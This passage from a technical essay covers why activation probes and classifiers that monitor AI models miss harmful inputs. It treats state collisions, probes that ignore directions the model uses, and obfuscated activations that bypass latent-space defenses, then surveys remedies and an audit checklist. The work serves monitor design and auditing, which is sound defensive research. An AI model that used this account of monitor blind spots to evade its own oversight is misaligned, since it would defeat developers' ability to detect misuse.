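Mistakes by a multimodal model also don't prove that its encoder merged two images. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes many simple errors, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken, to poor translation between visual and linguistic representations. Models whose visual and language components were better aligned made fewer such errors. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) examined the connectors that pass image vectors to the language model and found that an image kept fewer than 62%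 of its nearest neighbors on average. But a connector can change which images are neighbors without giving any two of them the same vector. LLaVA's connector lengthens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so the number of dimensions gives no reason to expect such collisions.

The case is weakest for text models. Exact collisions at the last token must exist among very long prompts, but tests at normal precision haven't found one. Texts that become the same tokens are easy to find, but the model can't tell them apart either, so the difference matters mainly if the system forwards the original text to a person or another program. A monitor that reads only the last token's state could miss a long harmful prompt if that state is nearly the same as a harmless prompt's. The model could still give a harmful answer, because its reply also draws on the earlier tokens. The theorems on collapse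 show that this is possible in principle, but they don't give a harmful example.

Harm is less likely to go undetected if the monitor reads every token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates a running summary at each token and scores both the user's requests and the model's work.

Many text systems also check inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, which Kramár and colleagues report are now standard for frontier models. An auditor still has to find out which traffic these checks cover. Alfano and colleagues note that running a second language model at every step of an agent's work adds cost and delay, and that developers often use such a model as a second stage behind a probe, where it may receive only what the probe escalates.

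A check on the raw text avoids the monitored network's collisions but makes its own errors. In a test by Alfano and colleagues, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations, a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful passages, while their probe caught 93.1%.

### What the probe reads and what the model uses

A monitor can miss harm even when no two inputs share a hidden state. When two hidden states differ, an auditor can check whether the difference changes the probe's score and whether it changes the model's later computation.

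| | Later computation uses the direction | Later computation ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe reads it** | Score and behavior can both change | Score can change while behavior stays the same |
| **Probe ignores it** | Behavior can change while the score stays the same | Neither changes |

Suppose a state has four entries, $h_1$ to $h_4$, the probe's score is $h_1+h_2$, and the model's output is $h_1+h_3$. The states $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,5,0)$ both score 1, but the output changes from 1 to 6. The probe misses the change because it ignores $h_3$, even though $h_3$ is in the state it reads. Nonlinear probes can ignore directions too. Alfano and colleagues' nonlinear probe first projects each state into a smaller space, which discards some differences between states before the nonlinear part begins.

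Probes can often read directions that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes some of the information in such directions as left over from earlier processing. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three multimodal models whether an image contained a certain object. Linear probes on the hidden states could also predict nearly every other attribute the researchers tested, including the colors of background objects that the question didn't mention. Those colors are unnecessary for a one-word answer, though they might be useful for a follow-up question.

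Sometimes a model's internal state contains information that the model needs but fails to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. So a better probe can sometimes detect a dangerous fact about an input even when the model acts as if that fact were absent. No probe can do this after a complete collision, because the internal states are then identical.

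Testing whether a model uses a direction is difficult because the test can create an effect that neither original prompt produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) distinguishes causally disconnected directions, which vary between prompts but have no effect, from dormant ones, which could have an effect but hardly vary. Suppose a state has two entries, the first disconnected and the second dormant, and the output equals the second. Prompt A has the state $(0,0)$ and prompt B has $(1,0)$, so both outputs are 0. If an experimenter shifts A's state along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ until its component in that direction matches B's, the state becomes $(½,½)$ and the output rises to ½.

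The same thing happens in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts a case in which changing a single direction in one component's state reduced a model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while replacing the component's whole state increased it by 8%. An auditor should therefore test a direction using the differences that real inputs produce along it, and compare the result with that of replacing the whole state.

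### How much of the state the model ignores

In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, estimated that about 86% to 94% of a hidden state's dimensions have no effect on the output. Their subject was steering, in which a developer adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state to make replies more polite, say. For a small $v$, the logits change by approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the state. If $v_0$ lies in the null space of $J$, then

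$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

so to this approximation $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect, and nobody can tell from the outputs which one the developer added.

This argument is sound, but the percentages don't come from $J$. Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and recorded hidden states at three depths. They computed the covariance matrix of these states, which describes how much they vary in each direction, and counted its singular values above 0.01. They found 57 to 63 for Llama, whose states have 4,096 entries, and 116 to 139 for Qwen, whose states have 2,048. They treated all other dimensions as null.

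There are several problems with this estimate:

- By the paper's own formula, the counts give 93% to 99%, not 86% to 94%. All six published fractions equal one minus the count divided by 1,000, which looks like a slip in the denominator.
- Two hundred states can vary in at most 199 directions around their average. If the researchers took one state per prompt, as their definitions suggest, at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have counted as null whatever the model did with them.
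- A direction can vary little and still matter. If one entry ranges over ±10 and another over ±0.01, but the output is 1,000 times the second, the covariance makes the important entry look negligible. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove a related result: a direction picked out by its average effect on later states can account for arbitrarily little of the states' variance, or arbitrarily much.
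- When Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors perpendicular to $v$ and of matching length, the logits moved 54% to 105% as far as they had moved under $v$ itself. Classifiers for five traits, such as formality and politeness, gave the replies similar scores, but the outputs had clearly changed.

The paper acknowledges that it didn't verify the link between the covariance and the Jacobian's null space, so the figure is poor evidence about how much of a state the model ignores.

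Direct measurements of Jacobians also show a strong imbalance between directions. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 text samples. They summarized each by its effective rank,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole path from the first layer to the last. It was 5.9 for a Gemma model and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B, which had started at about 326 before training.

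When the effective rank is 7, the other 4,089 directions can still have an effect. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.1 has an effective rank of about 20, although every direction has some effect. Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the Jacobians of four language models. A power law declines gradually and never reaches zero, so it gives no natural cutoff between used and unused directions. The Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied also follow only a single position through the layers, and a direction that hardly affects the next token may affect later ones.

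The effect of a change also depends on its size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes how language models damp small changes to their hidden states, more in some directions than in others. A direction that looks unused in a Jacobian may therefore have an effect when the state moves further along it.

Even an accurate figure for the null space wouldn't measure a monitor's blind spot, because the null space describes the map from states to outputs, while collisions come from the map from inputs to states. A probe can also read a direction that the model ignores.

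### Missed detections without a collision

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that probes can miss harmful behavior under adversarial pressure, some designs more easily than others. The models still behaved harmfully, so some of the states behind that behavior must have differed from those behind harmless replies. The result therefore doesn't show that harmful and harmless inputs produced the same internal state. The most likely explanation is that the probes ignored directions that the models used.

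A defender might object, with some reason, that the difference between the two failures matters little because the monitor missed the harm either way. The two can look identical in a log, and an independent check on the raw input may catch both. A defender who can add only that check doesn't need to diagnose the failure first.

If a request for malware collides completely with the question about bread, the user gets an answer about bread. But the user may get working malware if a probe ignores a direction that the model uses.

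A better probe or reading more of the network's states can help unless all the states match, in which case the developer has to change the network or check the input separately. Choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. Li and colleagues trained CLIP further on LLaVA's data with the encoder frozen, and added captions with "left" and "right" swapped. CLIP still got only 1% of the left-right pairs right, although the same encoder's patch vectors had let LLaVA solve most of them. *un²CLIP* retrained the encoder, and the new version did better than the original CLIP on image pairs chosen because CLIP confuses them.

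## Reduce the blind spot and check the remedy

Adversarial training, which developers often try first against manipulated inputs, can make blind spots worse. It trains a network to ignore small changes, including those that alter what an image shows.

### When robustness makes a network too invariant

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to the distance measure used in training to decide which changes are small. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input $x$, all inputs with the same label lie closer to $x$ than any input with a different label. Pixel distances aren't aligned, because shifting a handwritten 3 sideways can change more pixels than redrawing one stroke to make it a 5.

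Suppose the nearest input with a different label is 3 units from $x$, and some input with the same label is 5 units away. A network that gives the same answer everywhere within 2 units of $x$ may still misclassify the input at 5, so it can be too sensitive. A network that gives the same answer everywhere within 4 units must misclassify the input at 3, so it is too invariant, and it may still get the input at 5 wrong. No radius prevents both errors. An aligned distance, which places inputs with the same label closer than inputs with a different label, would avoid this problem. But finding one is as hard as solving the whole task, because anyone who had it could classify a new input correctly by copying the label of the closest example.

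To test this, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST test digits by at most 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make them look like other digits. They altered some with an automated method that used the closest training image of another class, and one researcher edited 50 by hand. Forty people then labeled the results. The automated images changed people's answer in 37% of cases and the hand-made ones in 88%.

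One of the tested models came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it from the correct answer. The model agreed with people on only 63% of the automated images, according to the paper's results section (the introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the hand-made ones. People had changed their answer for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that nearly always kept the original label would be expected to agree with them at about these rates. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the changed image shows something else.

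Robust models also agreed with people less often. On the automatically generated images that had changed people's answer, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while a model known for resisting changes of this size agreed 8% of the time. Agreement fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist larger changes. Accuracy on a normal test set doesn't reveal this, because clean data contains shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an MNIST image is an 8. This clue survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

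There is less evidence for images beyond MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change an image by the same pixel distance as noise nobody would notice, but they had no strongly robust ImageNet models to test. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that robust image classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones, but that excessive invariance isn't limited to robust models, so giving up adversarial training wouldn't remove the problem. Balasubramanian and colleagues explored level sets on ImageNet and found that adversarial training made the high-confidence region more uniform in one network and less uniform in the other.

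The evidence for the trade-off is clearer for language. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) studied how two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, judge whether one sentence follows from another. A synonym attack keeps the meaning the same and succeeds if the model changes its answer, while an antonym attack changes one word to its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

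| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, robust to synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, robust to synonyms | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so the antonym figures are somewhat uncertain. They also tried a data set of toxic comments, but left it out because adding toxic words fooled the models almost every time, so there was no trade-off to measure.

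The balanced version in the table acts directly on hidden states. In one variant, it adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

$$\alpha\,d(x,x_{\text{syn}})+\beta\max\bigl(0,\;m-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs' states. The first term pulls the states of synonymous sentences together, and the second pushes the states of a sentence and its antonym version apart until the distance between them is $m$. This is close to what a monitor needs, but someone has to know in advance which edits change the meaning. The results cover only edits of that kind, and the balanced models also lost more than half of the protection against synonyms.

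For images, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that training on both kinds of example at once made a convolutional network fairly robust to both, and worked better than training on one kind after the other. People had to label the examples, because the algorithm used in earlier work to generate them often got the labels wrong.

All of these results concern a network's answers, and its hidden states can behave differently. Tramèr and colleagues note that their argument implies nothing about the hidden layers. They cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which robust networks made it harder to find two inputs with different meanings and nearly equal logits. The finding that people recognize metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily also supports this. Adversarial training could therefore worsen a classifier's decisions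 while giving a monitor more information in the hidden states, so a developer should measure its effect at the layer the monitor reads.

### A loss that moves information into the logits

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed a different training objective for their invertible classifier, whose logits $z_s$ missed differences that the rest of the code, $z_n$, still contained. Their independence cross-entropy loss adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from $z_n$ alone. At the same time, the main network learns to classify correctly from $z_s$ and to make the second classifier fail. If the second classifier can't do better than guessing, the information about the label must be in $z_s$.

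The accompanying theorem uses mutual information, written $I(y;z)$, which measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$. The network is invertible, so its code keeps everything in the image $x$, and

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).$$

The last term is the information about the label that $z_s$ adds once $z_n$ is known. Suppose training has succeeded, so $I(y;z_n)=0$, and the images then change, for instance because a shortcut disappears. The theorem assumes that $z_n$ doesn't become more informative about the label, so the first term stays at zero. It also assumes that $z_s$ alone gives at least as much information about the label as it adds once $z_n$ is known. This excludes cases where the label depends on whether a bit in $z_s$ matches a bit in $z_n$, so that neither bit alone reveals the label. Under these assumptions, $z_s$ contains all the information about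 the label that the changed images contain.

The published conclusion, that $z_s$ contains as much information about the labels as the *original* images did, is slightly stronger. It also requires the change to preserve the total amount of that information. Shuffling the labels at random would satisfy the other two assumptions, but no part of the code would then contain any information about the labels.

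Jacobsen and colleagues tested the loss on digits with an added shortcut. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge identified the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. The networks made almost no errors while the shortcut was present. The table shows the error rates after the researchers removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
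|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but these compare an invertible network trained with the new loss to a network with a different architecture. Within the invertible network, the new loss lowered the error rate by 22 and 14 points. When Jacobsen and colleagues repeated their swapping test on the retrained network, the digits changed only in style, which is better evidence that the loss worked as they intended.

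This remedy helps only monitors that read the logits alone. Its guarantee holds only if the second classifier can find whatever information is left in $z_n$, and it doesn't extend to ordinary networks, which can discard information.

### Feature collapse and two-sided constraints

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs have the same problem. Such a detector raises an alarm when an input's hidden state lies far from those of the training data. But training a network to tell cats from dogs does little to preserve other information, so the network may give a truck nearly the same hidden state as a dog, and the detector then raises no alarm. Postels, Segu and colleagues call this feature collapse in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022).

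A common remedy is to make distances between states follow distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the condition, called a bi-Lipschitz constraint, as

$$K_L\,d(x,x')\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le K_U\,d(x,x'),$$

with $K_L>0$. The upper bound stops small input changes from having huge effects. The lower bound rules out collisions, because equal states would force $d(x,x')$ to be zero. It also covers near-collisions. If a monitor can resolve differences of $\tau$, any two inputs more than $\tau/K_L$ apart have states that it can tell apart.

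If a network's state has fewer numbers than its input, some different inputs must produce the same state, so the network cannot satisfy the lower bound over the whole input space. This is true of ResNet-50's final state, so the constraint can hold at best for a restricted set of images or for parts of the network.

Developers have two main ways to impose it. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss when the network's derivatives are too large or too small. This is slow, because training has to differentiate the derivatives again, and it guarantees nothing about the finished network. Spectral normalization instead limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. It works with residual layers, which add their result $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ changes distances by a factor of at most $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

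$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert(x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\rVert\le(1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Mukhoti and colleagues found spectral normalization faster and more stable to train than the gradient penalty. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten layers with $c=0.5$, it allows distances to shrink to a thousandth or grow by a factor of 58. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, show that such layer-by-layer limits are loose. A network with spectral normalization could fit the line $y=50x$ only once its permitted slope reached about 100.

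They built a network that controls both constants directly. Its output is

$$f(x)=\arg\max_y\{\langle y,x\rangle-F(y)\}+\alpha x,$$

where $F$ is a learned, strongly convex function. The construction guarantees constants of $\alpha$ and $\alpha+\beta$, and the developer chooses both numbers. The cost is an optimization problem for every input. The output also has as many numbers as the input and has to be the gradient of a convex function, so this is more useful as one component than as a replacement for a large model.

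The method by Mukhoti and colleagues scored 97.9% at telling photographs of house numbers from the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network scored 94.4%, and a method with a gradient penalty scored 93.7%. Another method with spectral normalization scored only 94.0%, so much of the gain seems to come from how Mukhoti and colleagues scored unfamiliarity rather than from the constraint.

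In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found that two-sided constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks but not significantly on harder ones, and they made the classifier worse on shifted images. For example, forcing a digit classifier to keep track of color made it perform worse when the test digits came in new colors.

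Charpentier and colleagues also tested a reconstruction loss, which trains a decoder to rebuild the input from the hidden state, but some features still collapsed completely. One likely reason is that such a loss usually averages over all pixels. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of an image's 784 pixels, and failing to reconstruct those 20 increases the average loss only slightly.

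In tests on rotated digits, Postels and colleagues found that stronger reconstruction went with better uncertainty estimates, while stronger distance-based constraints had no consistent benefit. This seems to be the opposite result, but they measured how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, which can improve even if some features collapse. They suspect that distance-based methods perform poorly because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. The lower bound guarantees the least separation between inputs that are close in pixels, and many edits that change a label produce such inputs.

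### Read more of the network

Retraining a large model to keep more information is expensive, and there is little evidence that text models lose the information. Changing the monitor is usually a better first step. If the monitor reads a second set of states as well as the first, two inputs collide only if they match in both sets, so the new preimage is the intersection of the two old ones. Adding a layer or token position can therefore shrink a blind spot but never enlarge it, although the larger probe needs more training data to use the extra states.

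In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a study of how a probe should combine the states it reads. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe could read every token's state at one middle layer. Most trained only on short prompts, but the tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code, with a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

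| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

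The overall error is a weighted average over all nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

The first two probes failed because long prompts dilute the signal. Suppose 100 harmful tokens in a million-token prompt score 10 each and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, so the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, which works well in short prompts. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens receive 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 1.5% in a million-token prompt.

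The new designs avoid this by taking a maximum. A MultiMax probe has several heads, and it adds up the highest token score from each. This catches almost every long attack, but a harmless token is also more likely to score high when there are a million of them. The selected probe instead computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token matters less.

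These gains came from changing the probe, since the network's states were the same in every case. An ordinary attention probe also did well after training on long prompts, so the network had not lost the information. That training cost 22 times as much, which makes the new designs attractive. None of the designs can distinguish two prompts that have the same state at every position of the layer the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues didn't test probes that read all layers.

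### Add a check that doesn't depend on the same states

Kramár and colleagues also paired their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the text of a prompt only when the probe's score fell between two thresholds. When about 8% of prompts were sent to Flash, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars overlapped. They also report that such a pair can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

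This arrangement works well when the probe is uncertain, but like the two-stage safeguard on Claude Fable 5, it misses collisions with clearly harmless prompts. To catch those, the developer has to run the text classifier on all traffic or on a random sample of the prompts the probe lets through. If the developer samples 1% of those prompts and the classifier detects 90% of harmful ones, each harmful prompt in the blind spot has a 0.9% chance of being caught. Someone who sends 100 of them has about a 60% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the classifier's errors are independent. The sampling adds about 1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on all traffic.

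The text classifier also needs testing. On prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise a harmful request, Flash missed 21% and the selected probe missed 42%. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

For images, the natural counterpart is a second network that reads the same picture. Combining ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers with those of another network of the same width still leaves at least $150{,}528-4{,}096=146{,}432$ invariant directions around an image, so the case for a second network rests mainly on collisions transferring poorly between unrelated networks. The second network also adds the full compute of another model.

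### Test again after every update

A remedy that works today can stop working when the developer updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, changed the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions. The probes read the last prompt token at one of six layers to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information or prompts that the model should refuse. Duan tested 2,520 combinations in all.

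Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a drop of 0.05 or more as large. Storing the model's weights or states in fewer bits caused a large drop in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information had large drops most often, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

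In most cases, the updated model's internal states still contained the information the probes needed. New probes trained on these states recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases that Duan checked. Another repair takes less work and needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map $A$ that turns new states into old ones, and applies the old probe to $A\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$. In a set of 216 probes, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost performance. For the two probe types that had lost the most, the typical recovery was above 90%.

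Realignment can't undo a collision. A good AUC doesn't rule one out either, because a few merged pairs hardly change an average over hundreds of prompts. After fine-tuning, an auditor should therefore repeat both the collision search and the accuracy test. After a change of number format, accuracy may need only a spot check, but the auditor has to measure the noise floor again.

An audit report should give readers enough detail to repeat the tests and to notice when they no longer apply. It should state:

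- the model version, the number format, and exactly which layers and token positions the monitor reads and how it combines them
- the distinction that the monitor has to make, and who labeled the test inputs
- how the auditor searched for collisions, how many inputs or pairs the search covered, and what it failed to find
- for each pair reported, the distance between the states, the noise floor, and whether the match survived the deployed system's own processing
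- whether the probe, the choice of states or the network itself caused each miss
- the results of every remedy on new pairs from a fresh search, with its effect on ordinary accuracy, false alarms and running costs
- which other checks read the raw input, and what share of traffic reaches them
- which updates require a new audit, and who is responsible for starting it
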